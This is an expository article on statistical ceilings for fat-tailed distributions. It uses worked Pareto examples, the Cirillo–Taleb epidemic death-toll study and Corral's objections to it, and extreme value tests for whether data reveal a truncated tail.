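# Ceilings on fat-tailed forecasts: when physical limits or evidence justify ruling out extreme outcomes

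## Fat tails, ceilings and the argument that an outcome is impossible

A quantity has a fat tail when its rare, very large values are likely enough to account for much of its average. Epidemic deaths, earthquake losses and the cost overruns of software projects seem to have fat tails. People who forecast such quantities often set a ceiling and assign no probability to values above it. They usually argue that nothing could produce a larger outcome, or that the evidence rules one out. Seismologists and insurers have argued about ceilings for decades, and the same arguments now appear in forecasts of AI progress.

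Epidemics show why a forecast might need a ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected the death tolls of 72 epidemics, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19, and fitted a curve to the largest of them. The curve has an infinite mean, so taken literally it implies that the expected death toll of a major epidemic is infinite. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, then 7.7 billion, so Cirillo and Taleb described them as only "apparently" infinite-mean and recalculated the mean with that population as the upper bound. The physicist Álvaro Corral disputed the fit in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), finding that curves without fat tails explain the same data equally well. But the same problem arises wherever a fat-tailed curve fits data on a quantity that has a maximum.

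### Fat and thin tails

The survival function of a quantity X gives, for each value x, the probability that X exceeds x, written P(X > x). In a fat tail this probability falls roughly as a power of x once x is large:

P(X > x) ≈ x^(−α)

α is the tail exponent. The smaller it is, the fatter the tail, and at 1 or below the average is infinite. Notation varies between authors. Cirillo and Taleb report the reciprocal, ξ = 1/α, and their ξ estimate of 1.62 corresponds to an α of about 0.62. Others report the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1.

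Human height has a thin tail, with most people close to a typical value. The tallest and shortest adult men on record measured 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8, as Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. Town sizes don't cluster in this way, and the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

One distribution will serve for all the worked examples: the Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent 0.5, for which

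P(X > x) = 1/√x, for x of 1 or more.

A draw from this fat-tailed distribution is the reciprocal of the square of a random number between 0 and 1. Half the draws exceed 4, one in ten exceeds 100, and one in a hundred exceeds 10,000. Doubling the threshold divides the chance of exceeding it by about 1.4, however high the threshold already is. On a normal (bell) curve, doubling the threshold from three to six standard deviations above the mean divides the chance by more than a million.

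The average is infinite because outcomes become only ten times rarer with each hundredfold increase in size. To calculate the average, we multiply each value by its probability density and add up the results. Values between 1 and 100 contribute 9, those between 100 and 10,000 contribute 90, and those between 10,000 and a million contribute 900, so the sum grows without limit.

### Truncating, tapering and piling up

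Suppose a forecaster becomes convinced that X cannot exceed H = 10,000. The Pareto curve puts 1% of its probability above H, so the forecaster must move that 1% to values at or below H.

Truncation deletes the 1% of probability above the ceiling and divides the rest by 0.99 so that the probabilities again sum to one. This spreads the deleted probability over the smaller values in proportion to the probability they already had, as if the impossible draws had never taken place.

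Piling up moves the whole 1% to H. This suits a process that stops only because it runs out of material, like a fire that has burned the entire forest. It is a strong assumption for epidemics, because every outbreak whose death toll on the fitted curve would exceed the world's population becomes one that kills everybody. Corral (2024) showed in *Moments of undersampled distributions* that Cirillo and Taleb's adjustment comes close to doing this, and sees no physical reason to give near-total pandemics so much probability.

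A taper makes the tail fall faster as it nears the limit, rather than cutting it off at a single point. A common version multiplies the survival function by an exponential that starts to lower it noticeably around a chosen scale. The table uses this version with a scale of 10,000.

| Chance that X exceeds | No ceiling | Truncated at 10,000 | Piled up at 10,000 | Tapered around 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
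| 100 | 10% | 9.1% | 10% | 9.9% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 1.0% | 2% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.37% |
| 40,000 | 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.009% |

The exponential taper leaves a little probability above 10,000, so it sets no strict ceiling, though far enough out the difference stops mattering. Truncation halves the chance of exceeding even 2,500, a value well inside the permitted range.

### Where ceilings come from

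Some ceilings are accounting limits, which follow from a total that the outcome cannot exceed. For example, the number of people alive limits the deaths in an epidemic. This limit doesn't depend on a theory of how epidemics spread, so it applies equally to influenza and to pathogens nobody has imagined.

A process limit comes from a model of how the outcome happens. The US Geological Survey tells the public that earthquakes of magnitude 10 or more "cannot happen". Its *Can megaquakes really happen* argues that longer faults produce larger earthquakes. The largest earthquake on record, magnitude 9.5 in Chile in 1960, occurred on a fault almost 1,000 miles long. A magnitude 10 earthquake would need a fault extending around most of the planet, and geologists know of none. The argument is good if the model relating fault length to magnitude is right and the inventory of faults is complete enough.

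Evidential limits rest on what has not happened. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, which would have been very improbable if the yearly risk of natural extinction were high. From this, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. This bound limits how often an event happens, whereas the earthquake ceiling limits its size. It also covers natural hazards that nobody has identified, because they were present during those 200,000 years too. It does not cover new dangers such as nuclear war, which the three researchers explicitly exclude.

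### The no-mechanism argument

The argument that an outcome is impossible because nothing known could produce it has four premises:

1. A value above H needs some mechanism to produce it.
2. Every known mechanism stops below H.
3. The known mechanisms are all that matter.
4. The forecaster can therefore set the probability above H to zero for the purpose at hand.

Few people would dispute premise 1. An earthquake is a slip on a fault, so a magnitude 10 earthquake needs a fault that can produce it. Specialists can assess premise 2 by measuring faults and calculating how much energy each could release. Most problems with the argument come from premise 3, because a survey of known mechanisms contains no direct information about unknown ones. For earthquakes, these might include an unmapped fault, or several mapped faults that slip together in a way the model does not allow.

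USGS has drawn two different conclusions from the same facts. In *Earthquakes, Megaquakes, and the Movies*, written for people who have just seen a disaster film, the agency again relies on fault length and reports no known fault capable of a magnitude 10, but it calls such an earthquake "theoretically possible" and very highly unlikely. USGS accepts premise 2 on both pages, but on the page with "cannot happen" it also treats the known faults as the only ones that count. The difference in wording makes no practical difference to a reader deciding whether to worry about megaquakes, and USGS may well have meant nothing by it.

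For other purposes the difference is large, which is why premise 4 includes the words "for the purpose at hand". Truncated at 10,000, the Pareto distribution of the worked examples has an average of 100. If the forecaster allows one chance in a thousand that the ceiling is wrong and the value turns out to be a million, that adds about 1,000 to the average, ten times the original figure. The chance of exceeding 100 barely changes. The forecaster can therefore round the leftover probability down to zero when estimating how often X passes 100, but not when estimating the average.

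Some ceilings do not depend on premise 3. The number of people alive caps epidemic deaths whatever the mechanism, and a long record of survival is evidence against both known and unknown hazards, provided the hazards are old. Process limits do depend on premise 3, so the no-mechanism argument matters most for them and is also most vulnerable there.

### A bound somewhere and a bound at H

People easily confuse knowing that a quantity is bounded with knowing where the bound is. If a quantity is bounded, there is some H above which it has no probability, so its average is finite. But the size of that average depends on H. For the Pareto distribution truncated at H, the average is √H, so a ceiling at 10,000 gives an average of 100 and a ceiling at a trillion gives a million. A forecaster who knows only that a ceiling exists cannot choose between them.

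Earthquake energy must have an upper limit, but it is hard to establish what that limit is. *Dragon-kings* (2012), a paper on extreme events, explains why there must be one. With a tail exponent below 1, an unbounded power law would make the mean energy of an earthquake infinite, and the rate at which the Earth releases energy would keep growing with time. That is physically impossible, so the power law must taper off and eventually stop. This argument doesn't determine the energy at which it stops.

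In his 1957 textbook, *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications*, the probabilist William Feller noted that actuaries set no upper limit on human age. Their formulas implied that some people would live to 1,000, in a proportion so small that writing it out would take 10^27 billion zeros. Feller thought this was biologically absurd but statistically harmless. He found a definite maximum age no more attractive, because it would mean that a person can live x years but not x years and two seconds. The demographer John Wilmoth, in *In Search of Limits*, shares this objection but adds that a maximum might still exist well beyond anyone's experience. Death rates could climb smoothly almost to the limit and only then rise sharply, and demographers would have no way to predict it.

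Feller accepted unbounded models, but his reasoning does not carry over to fat tails, at least for averages. The impossible thousand-year-olds in his example do no harm because they are too rare to add more than almost nothing to life expectancy. In the Pareto example, values up to 10,000 contribute only 99 to the average, and values above 10,000 contribute all the rest.

Even a correct, known upper bound may be a poor guide to where the tail ends. Corral calls world population "a rather bad upper bound" for epidemic deaths. In simple models of contagion, the size of the largest outbreaks grows more slowly than the size of the population, and Corral expects the same of real outbreaks. If so, the tail would start to fall away long before deaths approached 8 billion.

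### Infinite averages for finite things

Many statisticians use models in which a quantity's average is infinite, even when they know the quantity itself is finite. Chen and Wang (2024) defend the practice in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. They grant that the total amount of money in the world is finite, so every financial loss has a bound, but their short answer is that infinite-mean models often fit the data better. They cite many examples, including studies that put the tail exponent at 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and from cyber attacks, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses.

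Every sample has a finite average, even one drawn from an infinite-mean distribution, so the finite averages of past samples are not evidence against such a distribution. Unlike averages from finite-mean distributions, its sample averages do not settle down as data accumulate. In the Pareto example, the average of n draws tends to grow in proportion to n. A real ceiling eventually stops the growth, but possibly not for a long time. With a ceiling at 10,000 and only ten draws, there is a 90% chance that no draw would have passed the ceiling even without it. Someone with those ten numbers learns more about the next ten from the unbounded model than from knowing that the mean is finite.

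Chen and Wang's more surprising evidence concerns diversification. An insurer normally prefers small shares of many independent losses to the whole of one. But if the losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, spreading the exposure raises the chance of exceeding any given total loss. Capping each loss makes the averages finite, and in some models this makes diversification beneficial again. However, Chen and Wang also report work by Ibragimov and colleagues in which insurers facing capped, very heavy-tailed losses fall into a "nondiversification trap", where pooling a few losses leaves the insurer worse off than pooling none and only a large pool brings a benefit. The infinite-mean model correctly predicts the harm from small pools, even though every loss in them is finite.

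*Smooth Transformation of Pseudo-Power Laws*, a text on adjusting fat-tailed models for known bounds, accepts the description "infinite" when the upper limit is unknown, but treats it as a misnomer for war deaths or insurance claims, which clearly have a limit. A forecaster who wants the median can leave the ceiling out with almost no effect on the answer, since the median of the Pareto example is 4 with no ceiling and 3.9 with truncation at 10,000. Chen and Wang accordingly recommend methods based on the ranking of outcomes over methods based on averages. If a decision requires an average, the forecaster has to bound the tail or replace it with a thinner one, and Chen and Wang warn that such corrections "may give varying or even misleading results".

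## How much a ceiling changes the forecast

How much a ceiling changes a forecast depends on how fat the tail is and on whether the forecaster wants an average or a percentile. A few lines of algebra show both effects for a truncated Pareto distribution.

### Means and medians under truncation

A Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent α has P(X > x) = x^(−α) and a probability density of αx^(−α−1). A ceiling at H removes a probability of H^(−α), so truncation divides the remaining density by 1 − H^(−α). The mean is the integral of x times that density from 1 to H. For any α other than 1, it comes to

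mean = α/(1 − α) × (H^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − H^(−α))

At α = 0.5 the first factor equals 1 and the rest simplifies to √H. The median is the value that half of the truncated probability exceeds:

median = (2/(1 + H^(−α)))^(1/α)

As H grows, H^(−α) shrinks towards zero and the median settles at 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α = 0.5. The mean keeps growing.

| Ceiling (α = 0.5) | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Mean |
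|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.31 | 28 | 84 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 3.92 | 84 | 2,525 | 100 |
| 1 million | 3.99 | 98 | 8,280 | 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | 4.00 | 100 | 9,998 | 1 million |
| None | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | Infinite |

Raising the ceiling from 10,000 to a million multiplies the mean by ten and more than triples the 99th percentile, but barely changes the median. The ceiling at 10,000 removes 1% of the probability, which is as much as originally lay beyond the 99th percentile. A ceiling has little effect on a percentile only if far more probability lies beyond that percentile than the ceiling removes.

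The mean also becomes less typical as the ceiling rises. About 9% of draws exceed the mean when H is 10,000, compared with 0.1% when H is a trillion.

If the exponent α is 2, the ceiling hardly matters even for the mean. The formula reduces to 2H/(H + 1), so a ceiling of 100 gives a mean of 1.980 and a ceiling of 10,000 gives 1.9998, against 2 with no ceiling. The effect grows gradually as α falls toward 1, where the mean without a ceiling becomes infinite, so a ceiling may still matter when the model's mean is finite. At α = 1.1, the mean without a ceiling is 11, while truncating at a million lowers it to 8.2 and truncating at 10,000 lowers it to 6.6.

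The same pattern appears in estimates of banks' operational losses, which come from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, took published tail estimates based on 47,000 losses at 89 banks and added a ceiling of 100 billion, the value of a large international bank. For losses in corporate finance, halving that ceiling lowered the 99th percentile from 9,737.81 to 9,737.33. It lowered the expected shortfall, which is the average of the losses beyond that percentile, from 191,177 to 165,999, or 13%.

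Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the choice of the ceiling H makes little difference as long as its order of magnitude is right. That seems fair for a bank, which knows its own value to well within a factor of two. But if a forecaster knows H only to within a factor of 100, the mean is uncertain by a factor of ten at α = 0.5.

### Different ways to apply the same ceiling

Two forecasters who agree on both α and H can still get different means if they treat the probability above H differently. In the Pareto example with H = 10,000, truncation gives a mean of 100 and piling up gives 199, because piling up counts 1% of the draws as 10,000 each, while the other 99% average 100.

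A taper can give a mean above or below the truncated mean. An exponential with a scale of 10,000 gives a mean of 176 if it multiplies the survival function and 89 if it multiplies the probability density. Both are called exponential tapers.

Cirillo and Taleb use another method, the dual distribution. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, start from the fact that a bounded tail and an unbounded one look the same in data that stay far below H. They stretch the scale until the bound disappears, fit an ordinary fat tail, and compress the scale again:

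1. Choose a lower bound L and a ceiling H.
2. Replace each observation y with z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L)). Values far below H hardly change, while H itself goes to infinity.
3. Fit a fat tail to the z values, which have no upper bound.
4. Convert the fitted curve back with y = H − (H − L)e^(−(z − L)/H). Every z, however large, becomes a value below H.
5. Calculate the mean of y. Taleb and Cirillo call this the shadow mean, because it is not directly visible in the data.

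In the worked example, with L = 1 and H = 10,000, an observation of 100 becomes 100.5, one of 5,000 becomes about 6,930, and one of 9,999 becomes about 92,100. If z follows a Pareto distribution with minimum L, the shadow mean is

mean = L + (H − L) × e^a × a^α × Γ(1 − α, a), where a = L/H

and Γ(1 − α, a) is the integral of t^(−α)e^(−t) from a to infinity. At α = 0.5 this gives 176.

| Method (α = 0.5, H or scale = 10,000) | Mean | Chance of exceeding 9,000 | Chance of exceeding 10,000 |
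|---|---|---|---|
| Taper on the density | 89 | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| Truncation | 100 | 0.05% | 0 |
| Taper on the survival function | 176 | 0.43% | 0.37% |
| Dual distribution | 176 | 0.66% | 0 |
| Piling up | 199 | 1.05% | 0 |

The dual distribution and the taper on the survival function have nearly the same mean because the two calculations reduce to almost the same integral. Their extremes are very different, though. Under the taper, 0.37% of draws exceed 10,000. The dual distribution has no draws above that ceiling, but 0.33% of its draws fall between 9,999 and 10,000.

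The dual method is attractive mainly because it is convenient. The transformation contains only L and H, so a statistician can apply the standard tools for fat tails to the transformed data without adapting them. Taleb and Cirillo also prefer it to truncation because truncation leaves a "cliff", with a sizeable density just below the ceiling and none above. They say truncation gives the higher mean, particularly when α is below 1, but in the worked example, the dual method gives the higher mean when both methods use the same exponent and ceiling.

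In their 2016 paper on bank losses, Cirillo and Taleb tested the dual method on 1,000 artificial values drawn from a truncated Pareto distribution with exponent 0.8, minimum 100 and a ceiling of 100 million. The distribution's true mean is 5,940. The sample average was 3,516, and the dual method gave 5,922. Some of that accuracy was luck, because they had estimated the exponent at 0.82. With the true value of 0.8, the dual formula gives about 6,880, which is 16% too high but still much closer to the true mean than the sample average.

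### The study of 72 epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb applied the method to epidemics in 2020, having already used it on war deaths and bank losses. Their list covers outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths and gives low, middle and high estimates where the sources differ. By the middle estimates, the median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for about two-fifths of all the deaths in the list.

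Cirillo and Taleb used the world population as H, transformed the death tolls, and fitted a fat tail to the 25 epidemics above roughly 200,000 deaths. The transformation barely changes the data, moving even the Black Death only from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. Their estimate of 1.62 for ξ (1/α) has a standard error of 0.52, so some values below 1 lie within two standard errors, and at those values the mean would be finite without any ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data might bring the estimate below 1, but they prefer the infinite-mean reading because two other graphical checks support it.

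After converting back, they estimate a mean death toll of 20.1 million for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the sample. When smaller epidemics are included, the estimated mean is 7 million, compared with 4.9 million in the sample. They conclude that anyone who relies on the historical average will underestimate the risk.

The 20.1 million figure may be too low. The fitted tail above 200,000 deaths has a scale parameter of about 1.17 million, and the shadow-mean formula then gives roughly 57 million. The published figure matches a scale parameter of about 211,000, which belongs to the curve for all 72 epidemics, not to the tail above the threshold.

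Historical death tolls are unreliable, so Cirillo and Taleb tested how much their estimate depended on them. They made 10,000 copies of the data in which each toll varied at random by up to 20%, and another 10,000 with one to seven epidemics removed. The results still indicated an infinite mean. These are reasonable tests of the exponent, but they can't show the shape of the curve near H, because no recorded toll comes close to 7.7 billion.

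### Corral's objections

Corral disputed that part of the curve in a short note, *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020), and again in the 2024 paper on undersampled distributions. Both assume the power law for the sake of argument, despite the doubts raised in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), and examine how the ceiling changes it.

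One criticism is that the logarithmic transformation is arbitrary, because many other formulas also leave small values almost unchanged and send H to infinity, and nothing about epidemics favours any one of them. Corral defines a family of such formulas that includes Cirillo and Taleb's, and calculates the mean for several of them. Three of the others give means of 20.7 million, 11.7 million and 3.9 million deaths. The table compares the original transformation with other ways of handling the ceiling, using an exponent of about 0.62 and a population of 8 billion. Corral assumes a pure power law above 200,000 deaths, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 20.1 million in the original study.

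| Treatment of the ceiling | Mean deaths in epidemics above 200,000 |
|---|---|
| Piling up at 8 billion | 29.9 million |
| Dual distribution | 26.5 million |
| Truncation at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Taper on the density, scale 8 billion | 16.3 million |
| Taper on the density, scale 800 million | 6.6 million |
| Taper on the density, scale 80 million | 2.7 million |
| Average of the historical sample | 14.0 million |

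Corral found it "shocking" that the dual distribution, which Cirillo and Taleb describe as a smooth alternative to truncation, gives a higher mean than cutting the tail off at H. The mean is higher because probability concentrates just below the ceiling, where the density of the dual distribution rises without limit. The dual distribution closely resembles the piled-up version, in which about one in 700 epidemics above the threshold kills everyone on Earth, and those epidemics contribute well over a third of the mean. Corral calls the dual distribution "unphysical" for this reason.

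The same feature makes sense for bank losses. A $10 billion loss ruins a bank worth $10 billion, and a nominal loss of $15 billion does no more damage, so Cirillo and Taleb argue in the bank study that larger losses can count as $10 billion. This reasoning does not apply to an epidemic, because a prediction of 15 billion deaths comes from extending the fitted curve too far and gives no information about whether the real outbreak would have killed 8 billion people or 80 million.

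As an alternative, Corral proposes finite-size scaling, a method from statistical physics for phenomena that the size of their surroundings limits. If s is the width of the region in which an epidemic spreads, the density of death tolls takes the form

f(x) ∝ x^(−1−α) × G(x/s^d)

The function G is constant for small arguments and falls quickly for large ones, so the power law holds up to about s^d deaths, and larger tolls quickly become much less likely than it predicts. For α below 1, the mean grows in proportion to s^(d(1−α)). The exponent d describes how fully the epidemic fills the space available to it, and a forecaster has to measure it or derive it from a model. In a branching tree, a simple model of contagion, the largest outbreaks grow as the square of the tree's depth while the population grows exponentially, so even these outbreaks reach a tiny share of the population. On a two-dimensional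 grid, the exponent is 1.896, slightly less than the 2 that would fill the grid.

Both results hold at the critical point, where each case leads on average to one more. In standard models, an epidemic well above that point infects a roughly fixed share of the population, so population is the natural scale for its size. The historical list gives this some support. The Black Death's 137.5 million deaths were about 35% of the 392 million people Cirillo and Taleb count as alive at the time, and the Plague of Justinian killed about 29% of the population of its time. These tolls are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the worst epidemics have come within a factor of three or four of the ceiling. Corral's argument that population is a bad upper bound therefore looks weaker for these epidemics than for cholera or Ebola.

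Finite-size scaling can't yet produce a better number. Estimating d would require data on where the deaths occurred, or a simulation known to behave like real epidemics, and Corral has neither. The method does give a reason to expect a mean below Cirillo and Taleb's.

Corral's most damaging point is that the data can't show which curve is right, and it applies to every method in the table. The truncated, piled-up and dual curves are nearly identical up to about a billion deaths. If one of them were correct, a list of 72 epidemics would have only about a 1% chance of including a toll above that level. Statistical tests for a ceiling have the same problem. The mean therefore depends on the modeller's choice of curve, and Corral thinks it "pointless" to calculate it.

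Cirillo and Taleb do not appear to have published a reply, though they partly addressed the point in 2015, when they described exponential tapers as similar in nature to their own method but harder to combine with the standard tools for fat tails. That is a good reason for a statistician to choose the dual distribution, but it doesn't make the resulting mean any more likely to be right.

### The dispute over point forecasts

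A separate argument began in 2020 over whether anyone should forecast a single number for a fat-tailed quantity. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) had listed the failures of Covid-19 forecasts in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of the state's reopening, but 896 people died. They blamed poor data and wrong assumptions, among other things, and wanted better models.

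Taleb (2020) replied that the forecasters would have been wrong "even if they got the prediction right". Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) then made the argument more fully in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. They note that sample averages never settle down when α is 1 or less, and argue that convergence can be too slow to be useful even when α is above 1. At α ≈ 1.13, an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution.

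Ioannidis and colleagues agree that a single number is a poor summary of a skewed distribution, and say that serious modellers already use the whole distribution. They object more strongly to the epidemic data, which they consider a list of the 72 most noticed outbreaks in history. The earliest outbreak on it from sub-Saharan Africa dates from 1920. Taleb and colleagues answer that a study of extremes is supposed to select extremes, and that millions of missing small outbreaks don't matter. They also drew random subsets of 30 epidemics from the 72 and found similar exponents each time. Their reply answers the complaint about small outbreaks, but random subsets of a biased list share its bias, so resampling can't correct for any large epidemics in Africa or the Americas that went unrecorded.

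The two sides also disagree about how evidence on a particular disease should change the forecast. Ioannidis and colleagues accept extreme forecasts as possible scenarios in the first weeks, but would drop the implausible ones once researchers know how lethal the pathogen is and whom it threatens. Taleb and colleagues maintain that the scale of the pandemic may change but the tail will not. Ioannidis and colleagues seem to be right, because the 72 epidemics indicate what to expect from a new outbreak about which nothing is known, and a measured fatality rate can rule out much of what seemed possible before.

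Cirillo and Taleb's position here is compatible with the mean of 20.1 million deaths they published in the same year. A ceiling makes the mean finite, and they calculate that mean from the fitted tail, which they regard as far more stable than the sample average. But the calculation also needs a value for the ceiling, H, and a rule for the probability above it, and the historical data don't provide either.

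The probability that deaths will exceed some threshold is easier to forecast than the mean, and can be estimated even when the mean cannot. Taleb and colleagues accept this, but they consider such probabilities useless for managing risk, because an insurer has to pay for the whole loss, however far it exceeds the threshold. But Ioannidis and colleagues point out that there is no single worst case to prepare for, only percentiles. Somebody has to decide whether to prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and at what cost.

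## Whether data can reveal or refute a ceiling

The calculations so far took the ceiling H as given. If a forecaster doesn't know H, existing methods can estimate it from past outcomes, as statisticians do with the tail exponent, provided the ceiling is low enough to have affected the data. A ceiling far above the largest recorded value has almost no effect on the data, even when it determines the distribution's average.

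### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under broad conditions, values above a high threshold follow approximately the same family of curves, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The family is called the generalised Pareto distribution. For a threshold t, the chance that a value above t exceeds it by more than y is

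P(X − t > y | X > t) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, determines the kind of tail. A positive ξ means a fat tail with exponent α = 1/ξ, so the Pareto distribution in the worked examples has ξ = 2. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential. If ξ is negative, the expression in brackets reaches zero at y = −σ/ξ, so the distribution has a finite endpoint at t − σ/ξ and assigns no probability to values above it.

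A related family, the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, describes the largest value in each block of data, such as the hottest day of each year. It has the same ξ, and *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short* (Patel and Schneider, 2025) gives its upper bound as μ − σ/ξ, where μ marks the centre of the distribution.

An error in ξ that barely changes the fit to ordinary values can move the endpoint a long way. With a threshold of 30 and σ = 2, the endpoint is 35 if ξ is −0.4, 40 if ξ is −0.2 and 50 if ξ is −0.1. If ξ is zero, there is no endpoint.

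A ceiling on a fat-tailed distribution is also hard to detect because few draws land near it. A Pareto distribution truncated at H has a ξ of −1, because its density is nearly flat just below the ceiling, but only data close to H can show this. With H at 10,000, about one draw in 240 falls in the upper half of the permitted range. Lower down, the draws look like those of an unbounded distribution with a ξ of 2, and a statistician who fits them will find a fat tail with no endpoint.

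### Why a distant ceiling is invisible

A Pareto draw exceeds x with probability x^(−α), so about one draw in n exceeds n^(1/α), and the largest of n draws is of that order. At α = 0.5 that is n², or 10,000 for a hundred draws, and the median of the largest draw is about 21,000.

A ceiling at 100 million removes one draw in 10,000. Without the ceiling, a sample of 100 draws has a 99% chance of containing none above that level, in which case the ceiling would make no difference to the data. The ceiling starts to show only after about 10,000 draws, and even then an unbounded distribution has a 37% chance of producing nothing above it.

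| Ceiling (α = 0.5) | Draws per value above it if there were no ceiling | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one such value | Mean if the ceiling is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 3 million | 1 million |

The number of draws in the second column is H^α, which happens to equal the mean when α is 0.5. A forecaster with a hundred observations can't tell the last three rows apart, though their means differ by a factor of a thousand. The list of 72 epidemics has the same weakness.

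Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, calls the part of a distribution beyond the largest observation the "hidden tail" and calculates how far it can make a sample's average fall short of the true mean. He finds a considerable gap when α is close to 1. The gap is much larger at α = 0.5. If the ceiling there is 100 million and the largest of a hundred draws is 21,000, values larger than any in the sample account for more than 98% of the true mean.

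### Testing for a truncated tail

When a ceiling is low enough to affect the data, the largest observations are smaller than the fitted power law predicts. On a plot of size against rank, with both axes logarithmic, a power law is a straight line and a ceiling bends its end. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2015), in *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions*, build on a test for such bends that Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska proposed in 2006:

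1. Sort the data, keep the k largest values, and use the next largest as the threshold t.
2. Estimate the exponent as if there were no ceiling. The estimate of α is 1 divided by the average of ln(x/t) over the k values.
3. Calculate k × (t/M)^α, where M is the largest observation. This is the number of values above M that an unbounded tail would produce on average.
4. Raise e to minus that number. The result is the p-value, or roughly the chance that an unbounded tail would leave nothing above M. A small p-value is evidence of a ceiling.

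In the worked example, with a hundred draws and α known, the test rejects an unbounded tail at the 5% level only if the largest draw is below about 1,100. This happens 13% of the time when the true ceiling is 10,000. When the ceiling is 100 million, it happens about 5% of the time, the same as the test's false alarm rate.

Beirlant and colleagues add a test that uses all k values rather than relying on the largest. The test averages (t/x)^α, with α again estimated as if there were no ceiling. The average should be close to one half for an unbounded power law, and a ceiling lowers it. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) present this version to insurers in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*.

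If a test does find a ceiling, the statistician has to estimate α again, because ignoring a ceiling makes the tail look thinner than it is. With R = t/M, the corrected α solves

average of ln(x/t) = 1/α + R^α ln R/(1 − R^α)

The method that Aban and colleagues used then sets the ceiling equal to the largest observation, which can never be too high and is nearly always too low. The estimator from Beirlant and colleagues allows for the gap between the two. After some rearrangement it is

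H = t × [(1 − 1/(k + 1))/(R^α − 1/(k + 1))]^(1/α)

When the denominator is zero or negative, the estimated ceiling is infinite. The estimate becomes very unstable as the largest draw, M, grows. With a hundred draws above 1 and α known to be 0.5, a largest draw of 2,500 gives a ceiling of about 9,600, one of 5,000 gives 54,000, and one of 10,000 gives 100 million. Above 10,201, the estimate is infinite.

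### Deaths in earthquakes

Beirlant and colleagues illustrate their method with the 124 earthquakes between 1900 and 2011 that killed at least 1,000 people. Their plot of the data is straight for much of its length and bends near the end. For the 21 deadliest earthquakes, they estimate α at 0.90 without a ceiling and 0.43 with one, and they consider the curve with a ceiling appropriate.

These two exponents imply that, with the ceiling, no earthquake can kill more than about 1.3 times as many people as the deadliest on the list. Without it, about one in a hundred earthquakes above the threshold would kill more than ten times as many as the deadliest. The first test gives a p-value of about 0.17 for these 21 earthquakes, so an unbounded tail remains quite plausible at that threshold. A ceiling so close to the record is also hard to take literally, because it would depend on which cities happened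 to have a large earthquake in the past century or so.

A bend in the data can also have causes other than a ceiling on the quantity itself. *Fitting tails affected by truncation* (Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens, 2018) examines diamond sizes from a mine, where the curve bends because the recovery process discards some of the largest stones onto waste dumps. The same paper includes a Belgian river whose gauge may record too little flow during floods. In insurance, Albrecher and Beirlant note that companies inspect the largest claims more closely, which can thin the tail without imposing a strict limit. They model this with a taper.

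Even when data clearly bend toward a ceiling, the estimated ceiling may be far below any physical limit. Albrecher and Beirlant fit Germany's yearly flood losses from 1980 to 2013, measured as a share of the value of all buildings, and estimate a ceiling of 0.28%, although by definition the share could be as high as 100%. The estimate describes 34 years of floods under the conditions of those years, so an insurer would be unwise to treat it as the most that floods could destroy in a year.

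Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens call truncation "light" when it lies too far out to be visible above the chosen threshold. They say light truncation is practically impossible to distinguish from none.

### Infinite confidence intervals

An estimate of a ceiling ought to come with a confidence interval. To find the interval's upper end, the statistician includes every H under which a largest value as small as M, or smaller, would have at least a 5% chance. With F the cumulative probability under the unbounded curve, that chance is

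(F(M)/F(H))^n

As H rises, F(H) approaches 1 and the expression levels off at F(M)^n. If that limit is above 5%, even an arbitrarily high ceiling cannot be excluded, so the interval has no upper end. With a hundred draws and a true ceiling at 10,000, this happens about 87% of the time.

Bayesian methods have the same difficulty. Suppose the largest of a hundred draws is 2,500. The best-fitting ceiling is then 2,500, and it makes the data only 7.5 times as probable as no ceiling does. A ceiling of a billion fits the data almost exactly as well as a ceiling of a trillion, so the choice between them depends on the forecaster's prior opinion.

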